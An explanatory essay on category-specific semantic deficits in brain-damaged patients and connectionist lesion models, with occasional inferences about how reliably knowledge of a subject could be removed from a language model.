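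The same shortage explains how the network could lose functional knowledge of animals even though its functional units were intact. A functional unit needs input from other units to reach its proper activation. When a lesion destroys the visual units, their terms disappear from the sum in the first equation. For a living thing, those terms supplied most of the input from other semantic units. Farah and McClelland call this a "critical mass" effect. They measured how closely the activity of the functional units matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scored 1. After 99% visual damage, the match was 0.65 for living things and 0.81 for objects.

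The results did not depend on the exact design. Farah and McClelland trained the network for half as long and twice as long, removed a part of the training procedure that spreads knowledge across many connections, and tried equal numbers of visual and functional units. In every version, damage to visual units impaired knowledge of living things more than knowledge of objects, and damage to functional units did the reverse.

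In another experiment, Farah and McClelland left every unit in place and cut only connections from names to visual meaning, to imitate a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names. When he heard "dolphin", he said it was "a fish or a bird", but when he saw a picture of one, he explained that people train them to jump out of the water. With 80% of those connections cut, the network identified every picture correctly, but only 30% of the living things and 66% of the objects from their names. They add that this kind of damage makes a network fail on the same items every time, which supports the doubts about using consistency to test whether stored knowledge has been lost.

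EW is a problem for this account. The network represents all living things alike, so visual damage should impair knowledge of plants as well as animals, but EW did much better with fruit and vegetables than with animals. Destroying the visual units would also remove visual knowledge of tools, but EW answered questions about non-animals normally. Visual damage in the network also always harms visual knowledge of animals more than functional knowledge. Mahon and Caramazza cite several patients, including EW, who had lost both types of knowledge of the impaired category, with no special weakness for the visual type. They also mention a patient with the opposite problem, who was worse on visual than on functional knowledge but no worse on living things than on objects.

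Supporters of the feature-type account have responded by adding more types. Cree and McRae asked healthy people to list the features of many things and sorted the answers into nine types, including colour, taste, sound and visual motion. Fruit and vegetables scored highest on colour and taste, and animals scored high on visual motion, so damage to one type could in principle impair knowledge of only fruit and vegetables or only animals. But a patient who has lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables should then have lost knowledge of colour or taste too, and some patients with this deficit have no particular trouble with colours. Other patients have lost knowledge of colours without having particular trouble with fruit and vegetables. Mahon and Caramazza also object that most patients with these deficits have difficulty telling one animal from another, and the features needed for that may not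 be the ones that distinguish animals from tools.

The original division into appearance and use is probably too simple, and the more detailed versions have not yet fixed it. But the network undermines premise 2 even if it is not an accurate model of the brain, because it shows that damage to a system with no store for living things can wipe out its knowledge of living things.

### One system in which some things are more alike

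The similarity account explains these deficits by how easily concepts are confused, without assuming separate systems. A concept is a set of features, some shared by many things and some distinctive. Most mammals have legs, eyes and fur, but few have a tiger's stripes. Shared features tell a person that something is an animal, and distinctive ones tell them which animal it is. *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing* (Wright, Randall and colleagues, 2015) reports that people list more shared features for living things than for other categories, which makes living things easier to confuse. Damage that blurs fine distinctions would therefore impair knowledge of animals more than knowledge of tools, even if it affected the features of both equally. Such damage would also explain why patients often know that a duck is an animal but not which one.

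Tyler and Moss take this approach, and Tyler also worked on Wright's study of 14 patients with damage to the underside or tip of the temporal lobe, or to the occipital lobe behind it. Some of the patients had damage to the perirhinal cortex, an area deep in the front of the temporal lobe that other research had linked to living things. Wright and colleagues suspected that its actual function was to tell similar things apart.

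In one task a word appeared, then a picture, and the patient had to say whether they matched. The wrong pictures were either close in meaning to the word (a panther and a tiger) or more distant (a beaver and a tiger). To measure closeness, Wright and colleagues used lists of features that healthy people had produced for each concept. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are how often people mentioned feature $k$ for two concepts, their similarity is

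$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}},$$

which is 0 if they share no features and 1 if the two lists have the same proportions. The close pairs averaged 0.69 and the distant ones 0.20. The averages were the same for living and non-living pairs, so a trumpet and a trombone were as close as a panther and a tiger. This let Wright and colleagues separate the effect of similarity from the effect of category, which most studies of patients cannot do.

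The patients with perirhinal damage did worse when concepts were easy to confuse, both in this task and in a test of naming 207 pictures. Patients with more damage to the area tended to score lower. The evidence is limited because there were few patients, four of whom missed the second task, and because those with perirhinal damage also had damage to neighbouring areas. It still suggests that a patient with a lesion can seem to have lost knowledge of animals when they have actually lost the ability to make fine distinctions.

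Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, combine similarity with feature types. In their network, each type of feature has its own location, but categories do not. They wanted to explain why some people with Alzheimer's disease have category-specific deficits even though the disease causes patchy damage across much of the brain. In the network, the deficits arose mainly because categories differ in which features tend to occur together.

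Features that usually occur together support one another, as the units in Farah and McClelland's network did. If a few are lost, the others can compensate, but after heavy damage they may all fail at once. The same category could therefore be the stronger one early in a disease but the weaker one later, and Devlin and colleagues report that their predictions about this course agree with existing patient data. However, because the theory can predict either pattern depending on the severity of the damage, it is difficult to test without a separate measure of severity.

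Before proposing the domain account, Caramazza worked on a similarity account with Hillis and others. They argued that the space of meanings is "lumpy", and that knowledge of animals forms a dense cluster because animals share so many features that occur together. Damage to one cluster would remove many features of the same category at once, whether visual or functional. This explains EW better than Farah and McClelland's network does, since EW had lost both types of knowledge about animals and little else.

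The main objection to a single system is that the location of the damage seems to matter. Panis and colleagues point out that, in the similarity account, the extent and severity of the damage matter more. Hillis and Caramazza also described two patients with opposite deficits on the same test items, so the items themselves cannot have been harder in one category than the other. Defenders of a single system can answer that different lumps, or different types of feature, are in different parts of the brain. But if a lump has a small area of its own, their account becomes hard to distinguish from one with separate stores.

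The argument about language models would not depend much on whether such a lump came from evolution or from learning, because a developer could cut out either kind if it held most of the category's knowledge and little else.

### Models based on the brain's connections

Chen and colleagues tried to combine the accounts by studying how the relevant brain areas are connected. They pooled 49 imaging studies to find areas that respond differently to animals and man-made objects. They then used scans of 24 people to trace the nerve fibres between these areas and others known to handle meaning, and built an artificial network with the same layout. The network learned to connect the appearance of things with their names, their uses and the actions people perform with them.

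Chen and colleagues did not assign any layer to a category, but after training, some layers responded more to animals and others more to objects, in the same pattern as the imaging studies. Layers closely connected to those for use and action came to respond more to objects, because objects have more features related to use and action. When they trained the network without visual information, the preference for animals disappeared and the preference for objects remained, as in people blind from birth. The evidence from blind people can therefore be explained without evolved domains, although it remains compatible with them.

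They then damaged the network in several places. Cutting connections between the layers representing the back of the temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe made it somewhat worse at naming objects than animals. The layer for the front of the temporal lobe was a hub that all categories relied on, so cutting its connections impaired performance on both animals and objects.

Chen and colleagues imitated encephalitis, which begins suddenly and leaves patients time to recover, by damaging the hub in the same way and then retraining the network. This time the network ended up much worse with animals than with objects. The layers for use and action were intact and helped it relearn objects. Animals shared so many features that the damaged hub could not easily relearn to tell them apart.

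They checked this idea against 19 published cases of category-specific deficits after encephalitis, using time since the illness as a rough measure of how much each patient had relearned. In the network, relearning widened the gap between categories after severe damage and narrowed it after mild damage, and the patients showed the same pattern. Nineteen cases is a small sample, and researchers probably published many of them because the deficits were striking. If the explanation is right, some of JBR's deficit may reflect what he relearned rather than what the virus destroyed. Premise 1 would then be weaker than it appears from his scores, because unselective damage could leave a selective deficit.

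There may be other explanations for these patients. In an earlier version of the model, Chen produced the deficit for animals without any relearning, by cutting only the connections between the hub and the outer part of the visual area on the underside of the brain. Another model attributes the deficit to the virus distorting knowledge that semantic dementia only dims (see "Why semantic dementia usually spares no category"). The connectivity model's designers also gave objects more features of use and action and made animals overlap more, which helped produce the deficits. They based these choices on studies of what people know, but the choices mean that the model shows only a possible cause. And since Chen and colleagues trained it only on animals and man-made objects, it cannot explain why EW lost knowledge of animals but kept knowledge of fruit and vegetables.

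The two main camps have moved closer together. Mahon and Caramazza concluded in 2009 that domain and type of sense information jointly shape how the brain organises knowledge, and Chen counts them among the researchers who accept that connections matter. The camps still disagree about where the specialisation comes from. Defenders of domains think evolution prepared parts of the brain for particular kinds of thing, whereas Chen and colleagues think general learning produces the same result in a brain with the right connections. On both views, knowledge of an animal depends on several connected areas, which makes a simple store of animal knowledge unlikely. EW and similar patients remain the best reason to think some part of the system comes close to being such a store.

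None of these researchers was writing about language models, so the last column of this table is an inference about what would happen if a model stored its knowledge in the same way.

| Account | Why damage affects one category most | What it would mean for removing a category from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The category has its own system | A developer could cut out that system and leave the rest largely intact |
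| Feature type | The category relies heavily on one type of information | Cutting would harm everything else that relies on that type, and might leave some of the target |
| Similarity | Members of the category are easily confused, or their features fail together | There would be no separate part to cut, unless the category formed a compact lump |
| Connectivity | Some areas have closer links to the information the category needs | Cutting a specialised part would do uneven harm to several categories, and cutting a hub would harm them all |

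## Why semantic dementia usually spares no category

Semantic dementia destroys tissue at the front of both temporal lobes, much the same area that herpes encephalitis damages. Many people who survive encephalitis are far worse with animals than with tools, but people with semantic dementia hardly ever are. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, counted 30 patients with the disease whom researchers had tested on different categories with proper controls. Only one was worse with living things than with man-made ones. This is hard to explain if the region holds separate stores for animals and tools, because the disease spreads gradually and we would expect it to reach one store before the other in at least some patients.

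### Where the damage lies and what survives

Semantic dementia affects both sides of the brain, usually the left more than the right. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A unified neurocognitive model of semantics language social behaviour and face recognition*, scanned 47 patients and 20 healthy people. At the front of the two temporal lobes combined, patients with more damage on the left had about a third less tissue than healthy people, and patients with more damage on the right had about two-fifths less. How well patients matched words to pictures of objects depended mainly on the total tissue remaining on both sides. Naming also depended on which side was more damaged. Patients with more damage on the left named 30% of objects, and those with more damage on the right named 46%, perhaps because the left temporal lobe has closer links to the areas that produce speech.

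Semantic dementia is selective in one sense, because it destroys semantic memory but spares most other mental abilities until late in the disease. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) lists perception, attention, memory for events, reasoning and grammar as normal or nearly normal. For example, a patient whose doctor asks about their comprehension may reply fluently that they don't know what comprehension is.

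Semantic dementia also fits the description of lost storage better than JBR's illness did. According to Rogers and colleagues, patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same concepts from one test to another, and hints help them little. They report that people who have trouble with meaning after a stroke often succeed with a concept in one test and fail with it in another, and that a good hint helps them considerably. The stroke patients therefore seem to have kept knowledge that they cannot reliably use. The earlier doubts about these criteria still apply, but the most convincing examples of erased knowledge seem to come from a disease that erases knowledge in nearly every category.

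### Which knowledge goes first

Patients lose knowledge in a regular order: rare things before familiar ones, unusual members of a category before typical ones, and specific facts before general ones. A patient may still know a fair amount about horses but very little about buffalo, and may know that a camel has a mouth after forgetting that it has a hump. Healthy people find it easier to classify a picture of a robin as a bird than as an animal, but patients find "animal" easier.

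Things that are atypical of their category also tend to be unfamiliar, so the effects of typicality and familiarity are hard to separate. Rogers and colleagues assembled sets of three items that people rated as equally familiar but differing in typicality. They also paired specific items that differed in familiarity, such as cheddar and brie. In tests with up to 14 patients per task, familiarity and typicality each affected performance when the other was held constant, and patients did better on tasks that did not require precise classification.

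The order is easiest to see when researchers test the same person repeatedly. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who named the same pictures four times over a year and a half. The patient called an elephant "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal". The same patient called a chicken "chicken" in the first two sessions, then "bird", then "animal".

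Anand and colleagues collected drawings that 19 patients made after hearing only a name. One patient's first duck had a beak and two legs, but a year later the duck had four legs and a squarish body. Another patient's horse lost its mane, then its upright ears and its tail, and ended up looking much like the same patient's cat, although it was still bigger. Features that most animals share had replaced the ones that distinguish them. Drawings of man-made objects showed similar errors. One patient drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs of the same patient's tiger. There is less evidence about objects, because the researchers asked only the seven patients in an older group to draw them.

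Patients can still make broad distinctions after losing most of their other knowledge about things. In *Neural dynamics of semantic categorization in semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia*, Borghesani, Dale and colleagues report that 18 patients could name only 5.4 of 15 objects on average, against 14.7 for healthy people. Yet when the patients sorted pictures into living and non-living things, they were right for 92% of the living things and 96% of the non-living ones, not reliably different from the 97% that healthy people achieved on both. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the patients relied more heavily on visual areas than healthy people did. Some may therefore have been judging by appearance, so their accuracy probably overstates how much they still knew.

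This order suggests that tests of removal in a language model could mislead, though no source cited here draws the parallel. Damage that degraded all of a model's knowledge evenly might ruin its answers about rare technical details but leave everyday knowledge intact. If the target was a rare and technical subject, this could look like precise removal. A fair test of retention would need harmless questions that are just as specialised as the hazardous ones.

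### The hub account

The usual explanation for such a general loss is that the front of the temporal lobes acts as a hub. It connects the "spokes", which are the different brain areas that handle what a thing looks like, how it sounds, what people do with it and what they call it. When a person sees a robin, activity passes from the visual areas to the hub, which activates the name, the song and other facts about robins. *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence for this account.

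Direct connections between the spokes could do some of this, and some researchers think they do all of it. The argument for a hub is that things of the same kind often have little in common on the surface. A stork and a robin differ in size, shape, colour and movement, but people know they are similar and expect what they learn about one to apply to the other. A hub could support this by giving related things similar patterns of activity, even when they look different.

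The account also explains the order of loss. To retrieve a fact that is true of camels but not of horses, the hub has to produce the camel pattern precisely. If damage shifts the pattern towards that of a horse, the patient forgets the hump but still knows about the mouth and four legs, which both animals have. Knowledge of typical animals is more likely to survive because similar animals share their features, and knowledge of familiar animals is more likely to survive because people have learned it more thoroughly. *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage* describes a similar proposal, in which the region contributes to every concept but has to contribute more to the concept of Marilyn Monroe than to that of humans in general.

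Other evidence supports a hub for all categories. Magnetic pulses can briefly disturb a small area of a healthy brain. According to the 2017 review by Lambon Ralph and colleagues, pulses over the front of the temporal lobe slowed people down for all categories, while pulses over a parietal area that handles the use of objects particularly slowed the naming of man-made things. Damage to one side of the hub usually does much less harm than damage to both. Ding and colleagues cite a patient whose impairment was mild after surgeons removed the front of one temporal lobe and profound after they removed the other.

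The hub's exact location is less clear. Wright and colleagues point out that semantic dementia damages so much of the region that patients' deficits do not reveal which part is responsible. Scans of healthy people point to the underside and outer edge. According to the 2017 review, parts of the hub with closer links to vision contribute more to knowledge of concrete, visible things. Damage mostly to one part of the hub could therefore produce mild category effects.

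### Seven patients with each disease

If the hub serves all categories, it is puzzling that encephalitis damages the same region but affects knowledge of animals most. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers gave the same tests to seven patients with encephalitis and seven with semantic dementia. They chose dementia patients who understood words about as well as the encephalitis patients did. Each patient heard 64 names and tried to pick the matching drawing from ten for each name. The encephalitis patients averaged 90% and the dementia patients 86%, while healthy people got at least 62 of the 64 right.

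The patients then took three picture-naming tests. One had 16 pairs of living and man-made things, and another had 30 pairs of animals and man-made objects. The researchers had matched each pair for familiarity and other properties that affect naming. The third test, with 14 animals and 14 objects, required specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird" or "Rolls Royce" instead of "car".

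| Naming test | Encephalitis, living things | Encephalitis, objects | Dementia, living things | Dementia, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 93% | 48% | 44% |
| Longer | 61% | 83% | 45% | 40% |
| Specific names | 28% | 34% | 26% | 27% |

On the longer test, six of the seven encephalitis patients were significantly worse with animals. Only four dementia patients took it. None showed this deficit, but their averages are not very informative. One named nearly everything and another almost nothing, so neither could have shown much of a difference. A third, MA, named 57% of the animals but only 23% of the objects, a significant difference in the opposite direction. Better evidence that semantic dementia is unselective comes from earlier studies, in which more than 20 patients took the same test and showed no overall deficit for animals.

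### Deleting connections and adding noise

Lambon Ralph and colleagues suspected that the two diseases damage the same system in different ways. To test whether this was plausible, they built an artificial network with a layer of visual units, a layer of verbal units for names and descriptions, and a layer of semantic units between them to represent the hub. They did not reserve any semantic unit for one category or one type of information.

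The network learned about 30 living things and 30 man-made objects, with each set divided into six groups of five. Members of the same group, such as birds or cars, were similar. The groups of living things also resembled one another, as birds, dogs and fish do, but the groups of objects had little in common. The network learned to supply everything it had been taught about an item when given only its picture, name or description.

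A unit's activation depended on what it received from other units:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j w_{ij}a_j - 2\right)}}.$$

The constant −2 keeps a unit fairly quiet unless something activates it. With no input at all, its activation is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12.

The researchers damaged the connections into, out of and within the hub in two ways. For semantic dementia, they deleted a random share of the connections. For encephalitis, they kept every connection but changed its strength at random:

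$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \text{ drawn evenly from } -r \text{ to } r.$$

The largest $r$ they tried, 1.45, gives changes with a standard deviation of about 0.84. The trained connections had a standard deviation of 0.93, so the noise could be almost as large as what the network had learned. Lambon Ralph and colleagues call the effect of deletion "dimming", because less activity gets through, and the effect of noise "distortion", because activity still gets through but produces the wrong pattern.

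They set the amount of damage so that the network matched words to pictures about as well as each patient did, then tested its naming without further adjustment. After deletions, the network named living things and objects equally badly. After noise, it named living things clearly worse than objects, by about the same margin as the encephalitis patients.

The difference arises because the patterns for animals are close together in the hub. If the patterns for two things are a distance $d$ apart, noise has to shift one by more than $d/2$ to bring it closer to the other. For a dog and a fox, $d$ is small, so modest noise is enough to confuse them. The patterns for a car and a boat are much further apart, so the same noise usually leaves a car's pattern closer to "car" than to anything else.

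Crowding also has an advantage when deletions weaken the signal. The patterns for animals form one broad region that even a weak signal can reach, although the network may then settle on the wrong animal. The patterns for objects form no such region, so a weak signal often gets close to none of them and the network produces no name. In the simulation, these two problems caused about the same number of errors, which is why the scores for animals and objects were equal even though the network failed on them in different ways.

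### Three predictions

Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledge that they chose noise because they expected it to produce a deficit for animals. The match with the encephalitis patients is therefore weak evidence by itself, so they looked for other consequences that they had not built in.

They first predicted that dementia patients would name fewer things than encephalitis patients who understood words equally well, because dimming leaves too little activity to produce a name. As predicted, the dementia patients named just under half of the pictures on the short test, while the encephalitis patients named more than four-fifths. But the same naming scores had already shown the category effect, so this was hardly an independent test.

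The researchers also predicted that distortion would lead a patient to call a fox a "dog", while dimming would lead them to say "animal" or nothing. To compare patients who named about equally well, they took the four best namers with dementia and the four worst with encephalitis. The encephalitis patients did more often give the name of a similar thing, and the dementia patients made more of the other errors, especially failing to answer.

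The last and most surprising prediction was that, if crowding causes the deficit for animals, the deficit should shrink when the objects are crowded too, as different makes of car are. In the network, the gap between animals and objects was much smaller with specific names. The encephalitis patients' gap also fell, from 22 percentage points on the longer test to 6, and was no longer statistically significant. Very low scores can hide a difference, but one patient, JF, got exactly half of the animals and half of the objects right, which is high enough for a difference to show.

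Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that these patients "do not really have a category-specific impairment at all". In their view, the patients have difficulty telling similar things apart, which looks like a deficit for animals in tests that ask for everyday names such as "dog" and "car". This extends the similarity account and fits what Wright and colleagues found when they tested objects as similar to each other as the animals were, such as trumpets and trombones alongside panthers and tigers. If they are right, encephalitis supports premise 1 much less than it seemed to, because the patients would have lost precision in every category.

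The results for specific names don't quite support that conclusion, though. Five of the seven encephalitis patients still named more objects than animals. The average gap is small partly because of one patient, EB, who named 29% of the animals and 7% of the objects. Without EB, the gap would be about 11 points, and a test with only 14 pictures of each kind could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The results show that the deficit depends heavily on the level of detail, but they don't show that it disappears.

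The earlier encephalitis patients also fit the 2007 account poorly. SBY and JBR often knew only the broad category of a living thing, which is the kind of answer that dimming should produce in that account. The mismatch is not decisive, because defining a word is a different task from naming a picture, but it suggests that distortion was only part of their problem.

### Other explanations for the difference between the diseases

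The same network gives different results when it learns about different items. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes repeating the simulation with two other sets of animals and objects, each meant to reflect how similar real things are to one another. Deletions impaired knowledge of animals and objects equally with the first set, as in the original, but impaired knowledge of objects more with the second, which is not the usual pattern in semantic dementia. Noise impaired knowledge of animals more with both sets, although the effect was smaller with the second.

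The number of features explained the difference. Animals had about 42 features each in the set that reproduced the original result and about 36 in the other. When the researchers gave the animals in the second set more features, deletions no longer impaired objects more than animals. Extra features seem to change how well animals withstand deletions, while the similarity between animals makes them easier to confuse, so the general loss in the simulation depends on the balance between these two effects. The link between noise and a deficit for animals is more robust than the link between deletions and an equal loss across categories.

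"Dimming" is also a questionable word for deleting connections at random. Nearly half of the connections in the retrained networks were negative, meaning they suppressed activity. Random deletion therefore removes suppression as well as excitation, and need not weaken the overall signal. Shrinking every connection by the same proportion is a more natural way to dim a network. This affected animals slightly more with one set of items and objects slightly more with the other.

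Even if the simulation were robust, the diseases also differ in where they do the most damage. Encephalitis tends to damage the inner side of the temporal lobes more, and semantic dementia the outer side. In their 2017 review, Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest, much as Wright and colleagues did, that the inner area helps people tell similar things apart. This would also explain why the category effect shrinks with specific names, but it attributes the effect to the location of the damage rather than to distortion.

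Encephalitis patients often have other problems too. Six of the seven in the 2007 study did badly on a test of reasoning with patterns, whereas the dementia patients did very well. Poor control over retrieval might have made the encephalitis patients' knowledge seem distorted. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers think this is unlikely, because their earlier work found no category-specific deficit in stroke patients who have trouble controlling their use of knowledge.

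A more promising explanation is that encephalitis leaves patients time to recover. All the encephalitis patients had left hospital at least 18 months before the tests, and the 2007 paper already mentions that the distortion might reflect relearning in a damaged system. Chen, Lambon Ralph, Rogers and colleagues later produced a deficit for animals without the noise, by retraining the damaged network. People with semantic dementia still see and hear about animals and tools, but the disease keeps destroying tissue, so they have little chance to relearn what they have lost. The 2017 review still calls the difference between the diseases a "remaining challenge".

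None of this explains patients who are worse with objects than with animals. Noise in the 2007 network impairs its knowledge of animals most, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues do not claim to account for every pattern. They suggest that these patients have lost the connection between the hub and knowledge of how to handle and use things. This loss would be selective because the damage lies outside the hub.

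### Category effects in semantic dementia

Some studies do find uneven losses in semantic dementia. In *Semantic word category processing in semantic dementia and posterior cortical atrophy*, Shebani, Patterson and colleagues (2017) argue that "living things" and "objects" are such broad categories that they may hide finer differences. They showed ten patients real and invented words and asked which were real. The real words included 24 colour words, such as "maroon", and 24 shape words, such as "oval", matched for how common they are. The patients recognised 68% of the colour words and 80% of the shape words. Healthy people recognised nearly all of both.

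Someone who says "yes" to everything would recognise every real word, so the researchers also calculated

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of real words the person accepts, $F$ is the share of invented words they accept, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The patients' $d'$ was 2.0 for colour words and 2.4 for shape words, against 3.9 for healthy people on both. The difference between the two kinds of word is reliable, and an earlier study had found a similar one with words such as "grass" and "tomato". But it is much smaller than the patients' overall impairment, which extended to all five kinds of word in the test.

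Ten people with a different disease, which mainly damages the back of the brain, recognised 99% of the colour words and had the most trouble with words such as "under", so the dementia patients' difficulty with colour words does not simply mean that those words are harder. Shebani and colleagues attribute it to damage to an area for colour knowledge that lies next to the hub or overlaps it. They see no conflict with the hub account, since a brain can have both a hub that all concepts need and other areas that only some concepts need. The result is also closer to the feature-type account than to a store for a kind of thing, because colour is a type of information.

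DM, a patient with semantic dementia, had a different kind of uneven loss. *A selective deficit in imageable concepts* cites an earlier report that DM did better with abstract words than with words for things people can picture, both when defining them and when judging whether two words meant the same. Another patient, SBY, had shown the same pattern after encephalitis.

Knowledge of people may be another exception. In the study by Ding and colleagues, patients with more damage on the right did about as well as those with more damage on the left at judging whether a word matched a picture of an object. With famous faces and names, however, they scored only 38%, against 54% for the left-damage group. Healthy people scored 93%, so both groups were badly impaired. In *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants*, Gainotti reviews such findings and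 concludes that they do not fit well with a single, uniform hub. This matters for the dispute about categories because Mahon and Caramazza propose separate systems for only a few domains, and other people are one of them.

Simple knowledge of numbers is the clearest exception. Patients who can no longer say what a duck is can often still do simple calculations. Imaging studies link number words to the parietal lobes, which lie outside the most heavily damaged area. Number knowledge may therefore survive because it depends less on the hub.

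## What a selective loss can prove about storage

Simple number knowledge survives in semantic dementia, but this may be because simple sums are harder to destroy. Its survival therefore does not by itself show that the brain stores facts about ducks and numbers separately. Premise 2, that a selective loss shows separate storage, depends on whether any pattern of loss can rule out explanations like this.

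### Why one patient is not enough

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses the example of a damaged knee to explain why a single dissociation, in which a patient loses X and keeps Y, is weak evidence. A person with a damaged knee may walk normally but have trouble running, because running demands more of the same knee.

Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes a similar result that the psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930. Rats that lost more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, had serious trouble with a complex maze, but rats that lost as much as half could still manage a simpler one. Someone who examined a single rat with 30% damage might have concluded that it had lost a store for complex mazes.

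Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 to deal with this problem. It requires a second patient with the reverse pattern and damage in a different place. Two patients with memory problems show what the second can add. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to the later stage could explain his case. But KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about this, he told Warrington it was "theoretically impossible". The case moved researchers towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through that short-term store.

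### From two patients to two stores

Suppose one patient has lost knowledge of animals but kept knowledge of tools, and another shows the reverse pattern. A researcher who infers that the two kinds of knowledge are stored separately has to take several steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The patients have opposite deficits | The tests were fair, and the results were not flukes |
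| Both deficits are evidence about one kind of system | The two brains had the same organisation before the damage |
| Each patient now has the old system minus a part | Damage removes parts and does not add new ones |
| One part serves animals and another serves tools | If a category needs a part more, no other category needs it |
| Those parts hold the knowledge | The damage destroyed knowledge, not access to it |

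Davies calls the second assumption universality and the third subtractivity. Neither is certain. GA's years as a professional musician may have affected which knowledge survived his illness, and Chen and colleagues' damaged network developed its deficit for animals only after retraining, so it was no longer the old system minus a part. Davies also lists modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of fairly independent components. Assuming modularity makes the fourth step easy, but the dispute about categories is over that very step.

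The first step can also go wrong when patients differ in how severe their damage is. Mild damage to a single shared system might leave one patient scoring 60% on animals and 90% on tools, while severe damage leaves another scoring 40% on animals and 10% on tools. The patients have opposite patterns, even though the first scores higher on both categories, because the two categories decline at different rates. Devlin and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their network as the damage progressed.

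Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other, as well as each patient's two scores. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives the scores of two people with reading problems. CAV read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%), but PW read more concrete words than CAV (67% against 36%). Different amounts of damage to one shared resource cannot produce this result, as long as more damage never improves performance.

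### Two units that both categories share

Even a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test does not require separate stores. For example, a system might have two units. Unit 1 gives 3 points to animals and 1 to tools, and unit 2 gives 1 point to animals and 3 to tools. A category survives if it has at least 2 points.

| Units present | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4, survives | 4, survives |
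| Only unit 2 | 1, lost | 3, survives |
| Only unit 1 | 3, survives | 1, lost |

Deleting unit 1 destroys knowledge of animals and spares knowledge of tools, and deleting unit 2 does the reverse. Unit 1 also provides a quarter of the support for tools, but a researcher who saw only which categories survived might call it the animal store.

The result also depends on the pass mark. If a category needed all 4 points to pass, deleting either unit would make both categories fail, which would suggest a single shared store. If it needed only 1, both categories would still pass after either deletion, and the test would show no damage. The original pass mark would suggest two separate stores, even though the damage is the same in all three cases.

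If a language model stored knowledge this way, deleting unit 1 would look like a precise removal of animals. But tools would have less support, so the model might fail a harder test on them. Animals would still have 1 of their 4 points, and further training would need to restore only one more to bring the category back. A clean removal would have to take the animal points out of both units and leave the tool points in place, which can't be done by deleting whole units.

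Davies describes a similar case, in which both tasks use the same two components to different degrees. He also cites an example from Shallice of a double dissociation without distinct components. Two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field have opposite losses, but no boundary in the visual system separates the part one has lost from the part the other has lost.

### Opposite losses in a network that reads

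Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found opposite losses, one of concrete words and one of abstract words, in an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and it learned 40 words. A direct pathway led from the letters to a rough version of the meaning, which a loop through ten "clean-up" units then corrected. Both kinds of word used all the connections.

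Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tended to occur together, so the loop was good at correcting them. Abstract words depended more on the direct pathway. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters into the direct pathway severely impaired abstract words but had less effect on concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

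Damage to each pathway usually produced these results, but Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either one could also produce the opposite deficit. Two simulated patients with damage to the same pathway could therefore show a double dissociation. Plaut argues that studies of single patients should be treated with caution because lesions of the same size can have such different effects.

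Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network, which had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies were worse with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused greater impairment only for concrete words. A copy counted as having a deficit if its output was even slightly further from the correct meanings for one kind of word than for the other, so some of these deficits may be much milder than those of CAV or PW.

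Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's network is mostly about the word "module". The direct pathway makes a first guess and the clean-up loop corrects it, so the double dissociation did reveal a real division in the network. But a researcher could easily have concluded from the lesions that the division was between abstract and concrete words. Similarly, a lesion that removes virology from a language model might have damaged a part that does something more general, which virology depends on more than other subjects do.

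### Random damage and the cases that researchers publish

Plaut's usual results came from damage to two different pathways. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, used a network with only one pathway. It learned to turn 2,280 nouns into plurals and 946 verbs into past tenses, including irregular forms such as "mice". They made 1,065 copies of the trained network and removed a random 3% of the connections from each.

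The copies were equally damaged, but their scores varied widely. On regular verbs, for example, most copies were moderately impaired, while a few were severely impaired or almost unaffected. Scores for different kinds of word were only partly related, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue that such double dissociations are just the two ends of a bell curve, and that they could arise even for an arbitrary group of words. Damage also sometimes improved a score, which weakens the assumption behind Shallice's test.

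Some of this variation probably arose because there were so few irregular nouns. The undamaged network got 20 of the 26 right, so each further mistake lowered the score by 5 percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also damaged the network at a stage of training when it was still making many errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive then.

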